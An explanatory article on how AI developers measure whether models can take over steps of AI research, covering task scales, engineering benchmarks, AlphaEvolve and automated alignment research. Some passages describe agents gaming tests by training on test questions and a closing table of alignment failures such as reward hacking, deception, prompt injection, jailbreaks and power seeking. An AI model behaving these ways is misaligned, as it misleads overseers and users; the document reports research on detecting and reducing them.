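# Capability thresholds for handing steps of AI development to AI

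## The steps of AI development and what handing one over means

Companies that build large AI models now use those models to write code, run experiments and monitor the training of their successors. Here, a capability threshold is a measured level of performance at which a developer changes how it treats a model. A developer may use one threshold to decide whether a model is good enough to take over a piece of work from people, and a different one to decide whether the model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards. The two are easy to confuse because a single test result can bear on both decisions.

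Much of the interest in the subject comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Definitions vary. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from the company that makes the Claude models, ties the term to a system that could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic says it has not reached that point. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), a news report on the company behind ChatGPT, defines the term more loosely, as AI helping to develop more capable systems that can contribute to further advances. By this definition, the process has already begun. OpenAI itself describes "full" recursive self-improvement as still ahead and says it does not yet know how to get there safely.

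### From an idea to a better model

Suppose a team wants its next language model to cost less to train. Most such models use a mechanism called attention, which compares every word of a text with every other word, so the computation required grows steeply as texts get longer. Someone on the team suspects that the model would do nearly as well if it compared each word with only some of the others, a technique called sparse attention. Choosing that question is the first step. The team then designs an experiment, deciding which model to alter, how large it should be, and what result would count as success. Next, it writes the code and makes it run at a reasonable speed. It then starts the training run and monitors it for hardware failures and other problems. Afterwards, the team works out whether the altered model is really as good as the old one or only looks that way because of a bug in the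 comparison. The last step is deciding whether to build the change into the company's main model.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists much the same work. Researchers design improvements, write evaluations to judge them, build the infrastructure to test them at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the successful ideas into a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can delay the whole cycle.

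These steps take very different amounts of time. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. The researchers considered forming hypotheses and planning vital, but their descriptions suggest that this work takes up relatively little of a project. Even the senior researchers spent far more time coding and debugging. One researcher spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention.

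All eight interviewees expected automation over the following five years to centre on engineering rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. They thought AI still had too much trouble with reliability, open-ended planning, long contexts, deep reasoning and novelty. They disagreed about the pace. Two thought that agents (AI systems that take many actions to complete a task, using tools such as a code editor) would implement whole experiments from plain-language descriptions. Two others foresaw only a modest effect on research, and one interviewee called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), the longer report on the interviews, sorts tasks by how readily AI might take them over. It lists writing prototypes, debugging and monitoring training runs as easier, and high-level planning and analysing results as harder.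 Making code run more efficiently falls in between, marked as unclear.

According to Anthropic's account of its own history, from 2023 to 2025 its staff asked chatbots for short snippets of code and pasted the answers into a text editor. In 2025 and 2026, coding agents wrote and edited code on their own, sometimes entire files. Agents at the company now also run the code and pass hours of work to other agents.

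The 2024 expectation about engineering has largely held. In January 2026 research and infrastructure code was the largest category of work for OpenAI's coding agents, and in August high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output. The finer ordering has been less accurate. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's estimates that, from August to October 2026, agents succeeded at 58% of analytical assignments but only 43% of those that involved building research infrastructure. The comparison is loose because researchers choose what to delegate and may well keep the hardest analysis for themselves.

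### Epoch AI's list of tasks and its scale

Terms such as "engineering" and "analysis" are too broad for anyone who wants to know which work a model can take over. Economists who study automation usually break occupations into tasks, and for the United States they rely on a database called O\*NET, which covers about 1,000 jobs. Its entries for computer research are still very general. One of them is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposed a finer list for AI companies alone, with over sixty tasks in six categories:

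- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications
- Build: code and datasets
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and the serving of models to users
- Analyze: experiments, models, deployment and outside work
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions

Each category has subcategories. "Run", for example, covers monitoring runs in progress, keeping large clusters of hardware healthy, and keeping the service to users stable. Epoch AI split a task further whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times. OpenAI's results suggest that a single score for "running things" would hide large differences between tasks. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, did considerably worse at launching them, and succeeded 25% of the time at writing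 the software that serves models to users.

Epoch AI also considered sorting the tasks by stage of training but decided against it, because a task such as writing experiment code would appear in every stage. Epoch AI acknowledges that the list is limited because it follows the way people work today. AI systems may not need to write memos to one another, and if they advance the field in ways unlike human research, a list of human tasks would not capture what they were doing.

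Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI does. The examples in the table below are hypothetical and are not Epoch AI's own. They all concern one task, speeding up the code that trains a model.

| Level | What AI does | Example: making training code faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing, or nothing of value | An engineer finds the slow parts and rewrites them alone |
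| 1, marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text; the way of working stays the same | The engineer asks a chatbot what a warning message means |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | The model drafts a faster version of one function, and the engineer checks every line |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | The engineer points out the slow parts, the model rewrites and times each one, and the engineer picks which versions to keep |
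| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects course and approves | The engineer asks for a faster program with unchanged results, steers the model away from one bad approach and approves the final version |
| 5, autonomous | Does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement | The model notices that training has slowed, finds the cause, then tests a fix and puts it into use |

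Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective". They measure how much of a task AI does, but not how well it does it, so a company could let a model lead on a task and get poor code.

Anthropic and OpenAI now each use a different half of the framework. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how much AI research and development is done by AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this measure uses Epoch AI's scale, with the levels labelled AL0 to AL5, and that Anthropic put 26% of the work at AL4 in August 2026. Mint describes AL5 as operation with no human in the loop, which is slightly stricter than Epoch AI's "little or no" involvement. OpenAI sorts the output of its coding agents into the six categories. Anthropic's figure therefore measures how far AI leads the work, while OpenAI's figures show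 which kinds of work its agents do, so neither company's figures can be used to judge the other's progress.

### Handing over one step

Suppose the team with the sparse-attention idea has an altered model that trains correctly but slowly. Somebody has to make the training code faster without changing what it computes. Speeding up the code is a step, meaning a part of AI development that a developer can test and hand over separately.

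To test whether a model can speed up training code, the developer gives the model a sample of that code and sets the task, scoring rule and limits before it starts. The score might be how many times faster the code runs, provided it still passes the same correctness checks, and the limits might cover time and hardware. If all of this stays the same for every model compared, the test is a fixed evaluation. Anthropic runs one on each model it releases, using code that trains a small model. It also cites a human baseline, which is what skilled people achieve on the same task in a stated time. In this case, a skilled researcher takes four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

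To act on a score, the developer needs a pass mark, the score that counts as good enough. A hypothetical pass mark might require the model to match the human result, a fourfold speedup, in nine out of ten attempts, with no loss of quality in the model being trained. A candidate that reached a twentyfold speedup half the time but spoiled the training without any visible error the other half would fail, even though its average speedup would be far above the human one. One of Owen's interviewees said that when an unreliable agent tries a new design and reports failure, the researcher cannot tell whether the design is bad or the agent made a mistake.

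Handover is the decision to let an AI system do a step that people did before, with or without human supervision. A company may decide against it even after a passing score. Its real training code may be much larger and messier than the sample, or its researchers may need to know the code closely for their other work, an obstacle that also came up in the 2024 interviews. Handover also comes in degrees. If the model rewrites the code and an engineer approves the result, the step is at about level 4. Dropping the approval would be a separate decision that would require stronger evidence, because nobody would catch the bad rewrites.

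### Good enough for the step, or capable enough to need safeguards

A safety threshold is a level of capability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. It addresses the concern that a very capable model could cause serious harm, either on its own or because someone misuses it, whereas a pass mark addresses the concern that the model will do the step badly.

In the training-code example, a model that reliably makes code 20% faster and never breaks anything could be well worth using for the step, and its result would give no reason for extra security. The erratic model with the twentyfold speedups should not get the step, but its best runs might be a reason to examine it for dangerous abilities, since a safety assessment has to consider what a model can do at its best as well as what it usually does.

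OpenAI faced a safety question of this sort on 7 August 2026, when it had preliminary evidence that a new model, Astra, might have "critical" cyber capabilities under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. It then required researchers to run Astra only in environments with higher security. The trigger was the evidence about cyber capabilities rather than Astra's usefulness for any particular research step, and the restriction applied to the model as a whole. OpenAI found that in the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% for other models. The rise made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI takes this as a sign that researchers moved some of their work to models outside the new rules.

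The distinction is harder to hold on to when the capability of concern is AI research itself. A pass mark still belongs to one step, whereas the safety worry is about the pace of AI development as a whole. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic applies to its own organisation, shows how far apart these can be. If a step takes up a fraction *p* of all working time and a model makes it *s* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

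1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If speeding up training code takes a tenth of a team's time and a model does it ten times as fast, the team as a whole works only about 1.1 times as fast. If the model does the same for half of the team's work, the team works about 1.8 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast model could not more than double the team's speed while the other half of the work stayed as slow as before. Anthropic has already run into this effect, with human review becoming a bottleneck as more code came in. The calculation counts only working time, but faster training code also frees computing power for further experiments, and OpenAI names computing power as another constraint on progress.

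Estimates differ on how much individual productivity adds to overall progress. Anthropic has estimated that doubling overall progress this way would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes, where uplift is how much more people produce with AI than without it. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, disagrees, at least if uplift means something like people doing their work that many times faster. It guesses that a fivefold acceleration would be enough. If that guess is right, a company could go from handing over ordinary steps to doubling the pace of AI progress much sooner than Anthropic's estimate implies.

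### How developers decide in practice

Neither Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* nor OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives a general numerical rule for handover, such as a success rate above which people hand a step to a model. Some handovers appear to have happened without a formal decision. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with experiments that would not run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped its sessions. OpenAI connects this with anecdotal reports that coding agents are very good at this troubleshooting, and mentions no test that the agents had to pass first.

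Anthropic gives a figure for one step, code review. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to the company's code before they are merged, and a retrospective analysis found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. But Anthropic does not state what share would have been too low to justify using the reviewer.

Outsiders therefore have to infer the practice from tests, usage data and company policies. Tests show what a model can do when someone else has set the goal, and policies state when stronger safeguards are due. Usage data are the most direct evidence of handover decisions, because they record what researchers delegate and how often they have to step in. At OpenAI, in data through July 2026, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.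 Its researchers evidently find agents worth using on long tasks even when the agents need correcting, so their standard for supervised use is well below unaided success.

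## Tests on engineering steps with a fixed goal

Engineering steps are the easiest part of AI development to test because a single number often measures success, such as how long a program takes to run or how many errors a trained model makes. A fixed evaluation of such a step gives direct evidence of whether a model could take it over, but it covers only the work that comes after someone has decided what to improve.

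### How such a test is built

The starting code has to work, leave room for improvement and be the same for every model. A model given slower starting code would appear to make a larger improvement even if it were no more capable. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains ten tests built from existing research code and asks agents to improve the way each program produces a model. It includes a program only if its original authors really used it, it came with a fixed starting model, and the testers could recompute its score within half a day on one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip used for most AI training.

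The metric is the number that the model has to raise or lower, and the model must not be able to change how the testers calculate it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released Autoresearch, a small open-source system, in March 2026. Its agent may edit the training script but not the code that loads the data or evaluates the result, according to techntrek (2026), a personal blog. AI4AI-Bench is stricter. Its agent can check ideas against a quick approximate score while it works, but a separate evaluator that it cannot reach calculates the final score. The agent submits only source code, and the testers run that code from the beginning, so a partly trained model left on the machine cannot improve the score.

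A metric must also stay fair when the agent changes the model's design. Language models read text in fragments called tokens. A model with longer tokens makes fewer predictions for the same text, so average error per token would be a poor basis for comparison. Karpathy's system therefore uses bits per byte, where lower is better. This is the average number of bits the trained model uses to encode each byte of text it did not see in training.

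Without correctness checks, a speed test would reward a program that skipped part of its work. Other kinds of test need different checks. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) has agents take a language model that has learned only to continue text and train it for a task such as mathematics or programming. Two obvious shortcuts are training on the test questions and submitting somebody else's finished model. A second language model looks for both, and if it finds either, the run receives the original model's score.

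Limits on time and hardware affect which ideas are worth trying. PostTrainBench allows ten hours on one GPU. In one run that Rank and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.5 started training on about 203,000 examples and ran out of its allotted time after nearly six hours, with 38% of the training done. It cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished that training. With 48 minutes left, it started a short final round with 30,000 examples. The trained model went from solving none of the programming problems to 37.3% of them. The first plan might have been better if the limit had been a hundred hours.

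The limits also have to cover the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 on PostTrainBench in OpenAI's own harness and 7.7 in an open-source one. When two models run in different harnesses, part of any difference in their scores may come from the harnesses.

Testers repeat runs because luck strongly affects the results. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 30.8% on one group of PostTrainBench tasks, with a standard deviation of 50.8 percentage points across runs, which suggests that some attempts nearly solved the tasks while others achieved almost nothing. Repeated runs are expensive, so Rank and colleagues did three only for the leading agents in their developers' own harnesses and tested the rest once.

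Evaluators who run a test several times must also choose whether to report the average score or the best one. On one task in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, the best attempt scored 0.975, above the threshold of 0.9, but the average was below it. The average is usually the better guide for deciding whether to hand over a step, because a company that relies on a model for routine work gets its typical results as well as its best ones.

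The last part is a human baseline, which means little unless it includes how long the person worked. A fourfold speedup could take a person an hour or a week, depending on the code. Some tests have no human baseline. AI4AI-Bench, for example, compares an agent's code only with the existing code, under the same conditions, and makes no claim about what a human expert would have achieved.

### Anthropic's training-code test

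Anthropic's test of training code has most of these parts. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on tests and risks published with the model, describes the starting code as a small language-model training program that runs on ordinary processors, without GPUs. An expert's reference solution makes the code four times as fast. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if its average speedup is at least that large.

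In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup, a little less than the skilled researcher achieved. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 16.53 times in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. The models passed the researcher's speedup between May and November 2025. The comparison with people is less exact than the one between models, because Anthropic gives a working time of four to eight hours for the researcher but none for the models.

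The published series seems to stop there. Anthropic had said it repeats this test at every release, but its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has no new result. Recent models had passed the highest human baselines on many of Anthropic's automated AI research tasks, so the company did not run those tasks on Mythos 5.1.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it already described the group of tests that includes this one as "saturated or close to saturated". Saturation usually means that models score too high for a test to distinguish between them. The training-code test had not reached that point, since the result rose from about 17 to about 52 over the next few months. But Anthropic could no longer use it as intended, as evidence that a model was less capable than a skilled person.

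Anthropic warns against reading much into the size of a speedup, which depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. In another task from the same group, the model must speed up a kernel, a small program that performs one core calculation. Anthropic estimates that a person would need about one hour to make the kernel four times faster and about eight hours to make it 200 times faster. Claude Opus 4.5's best result was a 252-fold speedup. Its 16.53-fold speedup on the training code is much smaller, but both results exceed what a skilled person would be expected to achieve in a working day.

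The figures can be used to compare successive models with each other and with a skilled person working on the same code. They don't show that Anthropic can train its next large model 52 times as fast, because the test code trains a tiny model on ordinary processors, while a company's real training code runs on large clusters of specialised chips and engineers have already spent a long time tuning it. The progress is still large, since within a year models went from slightly below the expert result to far above it.

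### Two ways to score a result

The simplest score for this kind of work is the speed-up:

speed-up = old time / new time

If a program took 100 minutes and now takes 10, the speed-up is 10. Many tests have no running time to compare, or combine tasks measured in different units. They often use a normalised score instead:

normalised score = (result − start) / (reference − start)

The starting code scores 0 and the reference solution scores 1. Suppose the starting code takes 100 minutes to run, an expert's reference solution cuts that to 25 minutes, and the model's solution cuts it to 10. The model then scores (10 − 100) / (25 − 100) = 1.2, somewhat better than the expert.

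The two scores can make the same progress look very different. The table below applies both to Anthropic's series, assuming for illustration that the original program takes 100 minutes. The last column uses the logarithm of the running time instead of the time itself.

| Result | Speed-up | Minutes needed | Normalised, time | Normalised, log of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
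| Claude Opus 4 | about 3 | 33.3 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Expert reference | 4 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53 | 6.0 | 1.25 | 2.02 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 52 | 1.9 | 1.31 | 2.85 |

Mythos Preview's program ran three times as fast as Opus 4.5's, but this saved little time because only six minutes were left to save. The minutes saved matter more to a team that runs the program once a day, while the ratio matters more to a team that wants to fit as many experiments as possible into a fixed amount of computing time.

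AI4AI-Bench has the same problem with perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a language model is about the next token. A perplexity of 53.4 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 53 equally likely options, and a perplexity of 1 is perfect prediction. One agent lowered it from 53.4 to 16.2. Chi and colleagues count this as 30% of the distance to perfect prediction, rather than the 71% the raw perplexities would give, because they first take logarithms to put perplexity on the same scale as other measures of prediction error.

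### RE-Bench and the effect of more time

The best-known early comparison between agents and people on this kind of work is *RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., 2024), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It has seven environments, each with working code, a GPU-based task and a score that participants could check as they worked. In one, participants had to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model without changing its behaviour. Others involved writing a fast kernel, repairing a damaged model or predicting the best settings for a large training run from small experiments. *RE-Bench* normalises scores as shown above, with the starting solution at 0 and a strong reference solution at 1.

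Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They made some progress in 82% of the attempts and equalled or beat the reference solution in 24%. The agents, built on the leading models of 2024, could use their time for one long attempt or for several short ones, with only the best counted.

The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours for each environment. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the best agent with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, which helped most when time was short. People spent much of the first two hours getting to know the code, but made better use of the hours that followed.

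Agents would have seemed ready to take over the work to a developer who saw only the two-hour result, but not to one who saw only the 32-hour result. A test's time limit should therefore be close to the time the real step takes.

Anthropic's results a year later suggest that the crossing point had moved. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the estimated eight-hour human result on the kernel task. On a task that required writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) for an unfamiliar programming language, it passed 69.37% of the complex tests, short of the 90% threshold that Anthropic estimates would take a person 40 hours to reach. These human figures are estimates rather than results from a timed contest like RE-Bench, so the two sets of results cannot be plotted as one curve.

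METR now uses other tasks. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, it tested the model on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. METR considers it plausible that Anthropic trained the models specifically for tasks of this kind, which would make the result a weaker guide to other engineering work. Fixed evaluations of engineering steps also usually have a clear, continuous measure of success and plentiful feedback, and according to Anthropic's card, METR found that current frontier models are especially strong under those conditions.

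### Three tests from 2026

Autoresearch is more a working method than a test, but it keeps the same parts fixed. Karpathy (2026) gives an agent the code for training a small language model. The agent changes the code, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the result improves and discards it otherwise, then repeats the process. It can run about a hundred experiments overnight, and VentureBeat reports 126 in one night.

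The longest run with available figures lasted two days. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, which made it train 11% faster. An agent that tries 700 changes against the same score will probably keep a few that helped only by chance, or only at that model size, but the gain on the larger model suggests that at least some of the improvements were real.

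An 11% gain is far smaller than a 52-fold one, but the starting code was very different. Autoresearch grew out of nanochat, a program that skilled researchers had spent months tuning. *Auto-research*, a personal newsletter by adlrocha, describes a separate session of ten and a half hours in which the agent improved bits per byte by 2.82%. The largest gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of data the model processes before each update. The agent also found an oversight by the researchers, who had not applied regularisation, a standard technique against overfitting, to one group of the model's parameters.

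Changing the batch size is tuning, which conventional software can also do. Chi and colleagues cite a comparison in which autoresearch's edits behaved like a search through settings and performed worse than two established optimisation methods. A team deciding whether to hand over tuning would need to compare the agent with such methods as well as with its own engineers, because there is little reason to use an agent that outperforms the engineers but not a free optimiser.

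PostTrainBench covers a larger step, post-training, which turns a model trained only to continue text into a useful assistant. Each agent works on 28 combinations of four small models and seven benchmarks, and receives no starting code or training data. The reference for comparison is the official version of each model, post-trained by its developer.

The untrained models score 7.5 on average and the official versions 51.1. The best agent in the original study, Claude Opus 4.6, brought its models to 23.2. That is a normalised score of (23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5) = 0.36, or a little over a third of the way from the untrained models to the official versions. Scores had risen quickly, from 9.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 17.1 for Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later. More recently, *TrainExplorer* (2026), which follows the official protocol, reports 32.9 for Claude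 Opus 4.8. With the same start and reference scores, that would be 0.58 when normalised.

The normalised scores for Opus 4.6 varied widely across the seven benchmarks. Its weighted average of 0.36 is also the plain average of these scores, because Rank and colleagues give each benchmark a weight of 1 / (official score − untrained score). The normalised score was 0.89 on function calling, where a model has to produce correctly formatted commands for other software, and 0.09 on creative writing.

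Scores also depend heavily on where the scale starts. The untrained models often fail because they do not give their answers in the required format. Showing them a few worked examples raises their average from 7.5 to 18.1 without any training. Measured from 18.1, Opus 4.6 covered only about 0.15 of the distance. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, it earned a normalised score of 0.61, but the models it trained answered 25.5% correctly, about what random guessing would achieve. Much of the apparent gain on those questions may come from the models learning to answer in the right format.

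The reference is not a fair human baseline either, because the human teams had more resources but a broader task. Official post-training takes thousands of GPU hours and a team of experts, while the agents have ten hours on one GPU. But the official models must handle many kinds of request, while the agent prepares its model for a single benchmark. This narrower goal explains how GPT-5.1 Codex Max could bring one of the small models to 89% on function calling when Google's official version reached 67%. The result supports handing over a narrow post-training job with a clear score, but gives much less support for handing over the post-training of a general assistant.

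In AI4AI-Bench, a harder test, an agent has four hours on one GPU to improve a training algorithm, the rules by which a model learns. The testers then run the agent's code for up to twelve hours. The original algorithm scores 0.1, and the best possible value of the metric scores 1.0. Improvements are scored linearly between these two points, so an agent that closes half the gap scores 0.55.

Chi and colleagues tested six systems in 29 configurations on all ten tasks. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, which corresponds to about a sixth of the remaining distance. The average across all attempts was 0.166. Of the 290 attempts, 124 scored below 0.1, which means the agent either made the code worse or failed to produce a usable model.

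These figures look worse than they are because the top of the scale is often unattainable. For perplexity, a top score would require predicting every token of ordinary text with certainty, which no language model could do. The share of failed attempts is more useful for a handover decision. An algorithm that makes results worse two times in five needs a check before anyone builds on it, even if its successes are impressive.

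The study also shows how much a single task can affect an average. Opus 5 got a perfect score on a board-puzzle task at three of its five effort settings, but at the two highest, which let it reason longest, it solved less than a quarter of the held-out puzzles. Its best average across all tasks was 0.288, at medium effort. Without the puzzle task, it averaged higher at the highest setting (0.231) than at medium (0.209). Each configuration had only one attempt per task, so chance may explain much of the puzzle result.

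Chi and colleagues also examined what the agents had changed. Of the 263 submissions with a change they could classify, 141 changed only things like running time, settings or which saved model to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learned, and scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the first group. Stronger systems made the second kind of change more often, so it may not explain the whole difference in scores. Agents with a fixed goal can evidently still do very different kinds of work, and the score alone is not enough to tell which kind an agent did.

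### AlphaEvolve

Unlike the tests above, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve shows what happens when a company adopts an agent's improvements, because Google has used several of AlphaEvolve's results in its own systems.

A person gives AlphaEvolve instructions, a working program and an automatic evaluator, and language models then propose changes to the program. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system compiles and scores each new version, and returns only correct, highly ranked versions to the pool from which it draws the next ones. It also keeps some variety in the pool so the search does not settle too early on one approach. AlphaEvolve resembles autoresearch, but it develops many versions side by side, while autoresearch keeps or undoes each change to a single current version.

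One application of AlphaEvolve was a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models. The kernel multiplies large tables of numbers by cutting them into tiles, and the best way to cut them depends on the chip. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve received no details of the hardware and worked only from measured running times. Its rules for choosing the tiles made the kernel 23% faster on average than rules written by human experts did.

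In *AlphaEvolve*, the original report from Google DeepMind, Novikov and colleagues (2025) collected the table sizes that users of the kernel needed, let AlphaEvolve work with half of them and measured the result on the other half. The evaluator measured a 23% gain for the kernel, but when the improved rules went into production, they cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the two figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of training time. A 1% saving is still valuable when a training run is very expensive.

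Google also used AlphaEvolve to find a better rule for Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. Because a mistake could disrupt services across the company, a simulator based on records of past workloads evaluated the candidate rules. Novikov and colleagues tested the new rule on more recent workloads that the search had not used, then measured its effect in the real data centres after it was introduced. The rule recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. Novikov and colleagues also considered it an advantage over a neural network trained for the same job that the rule is a short piece of code engineers can read and correct. A third change removed unnecessary logic from a chip design, and Google's chip designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly.

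In each case, Google handed the search for a better component to AI but kept the decision to use it. A high score from the evaluator was enough to justify checking a change, but Google put it into production only after further evidence from data outside the search, measurements in use or expert review.

Later work at Google shows that this can still require considerable human effort. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity to detect misuse. One large run generated and evaluated about 2,500 designs. The researchers trained each design several times from different random starting points, so that a design would not win because of one lucky run. They usually did a small run before a large one, and found that results on held-out data lagged behind the score AlphaEvolve was optimising.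 They had to find out why and correct the set-up before they could trust a longer search.

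## Tests on research steps

In the engineering tests, someone had already decided what to improve. Research also involves forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment to test it and interpreting the result. A test can leave these choices to the model and still be the same for every model if people fix the problem and the scoring in advance. The team with the sparse-attention idea could ask an agent to halve the cost of training on long texts without making the model less accurate. The agent might try sparse attention, a different training schedule or something nobody on the team had considered. The team would measure cost and accuracy the same way whatever the agent chose.

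### A weak model supervising a strong one

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project of this kind on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model supplies the training signal for a stronger one. This is a problem in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. If models become more capable than people, people will have to train systems whose work they cannot fully check. The weak model stands in for those people.

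In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used an open model with half a billion parameters as the teacher and one with four billion as the student. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The teacher labelled the training examples, often wrongly, and the agents had to train the student to outperform the teacher without ever seeing the correct labels.

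Two measurements set the scale. The floor is the teacher's own score. The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on the correct labels. Any method then falls somewhere on this scale:

share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The score is normalised as in the engineering tests, with the floor as the start and the ceiling as the reference. If the teacher is right 60% of the time (the floor) and the student could reach 80% with correct labels (the ceiling), a method that brings the student to 70% recovers half of the gap.

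For a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best result recovered 23% of the gap, which would bring the student to 64.6% in the made-up example. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, each in its own isolated workspace, and shared findings and code through a forum and a common store. They recovered 97% of the gap, which would bring the student to 79.4%, after 800 combined hours of work that cost about $18,000.

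If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. They also tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The costs were probably closer than the hours. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic gives for its human researchers in a later study, the researchers' time would have come to about $16,800, roughly what the agents cost. The agents made about four times as much progress.

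Besides the problem and the score, Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as giving some training examples more weight than others. Without these directions the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made less progress, although they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had. Agents given more detailed guidance in the form of a fixed sequence of planning, coding and training did worse than agents with no set procedure, because the sequence pushed them into full experiments before they had tested the assumption behind an idea in a small one.

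The agents' methods were less successful on other problems. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, gives results for two methods the agents had developed on the chat data. The best one recovered 94% of the gap on a mathematics task and 47% on a coding task. The second recovered 75% on mathematics but made coding results worse. It relied on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

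Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the systems it uses to train its commercial models. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment, so the trial doesn't show how the best method would have done. They suspect the gain was small because they drew out the larger model's preferences too crudely. Whatever the cause, a developer that handed over this step would still need people or a second set of tests to find out which discoveries work on the models it cares about.

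### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic acknowledges that the weak-to-strong problem was unusually suited to automation because it has a single objective measure of success. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applied a similar approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour that each already had several benchmarks. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to find ways to train small open models, with two to seven billion parameters, to behave better. The last column shows how much of the gap to a perfect score the best method closed.

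| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it privately "knows" to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request disguised by an adversarial prompt | 67% |
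| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an unnecessary advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
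| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's stated belief instead of keeping to the truth | 26% |

These percentages are not comparable with the 97% from April, because the April ceiling was a score the student had reached with correct labels. The top of this scale is a perfect score, which may be unattainable, as in AI4AI-Bench.

Each run began with a literature review by four separate agents. Five research agents then worked on the same failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In every round, an agent chose a method and wrote a short paper explaining it, with at least five references and no results. One monitoring model read the code and rejected it if it used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Another monitor checked that the paper described the code accurately. After passing both checks, the agent could train the small model for about half an hour on one GPU and submit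 it to a separate evaluator. The result went on a leaderboard that all five agents could see. The paper was frozen before training, so an agent could not invent a justification to fit the score.

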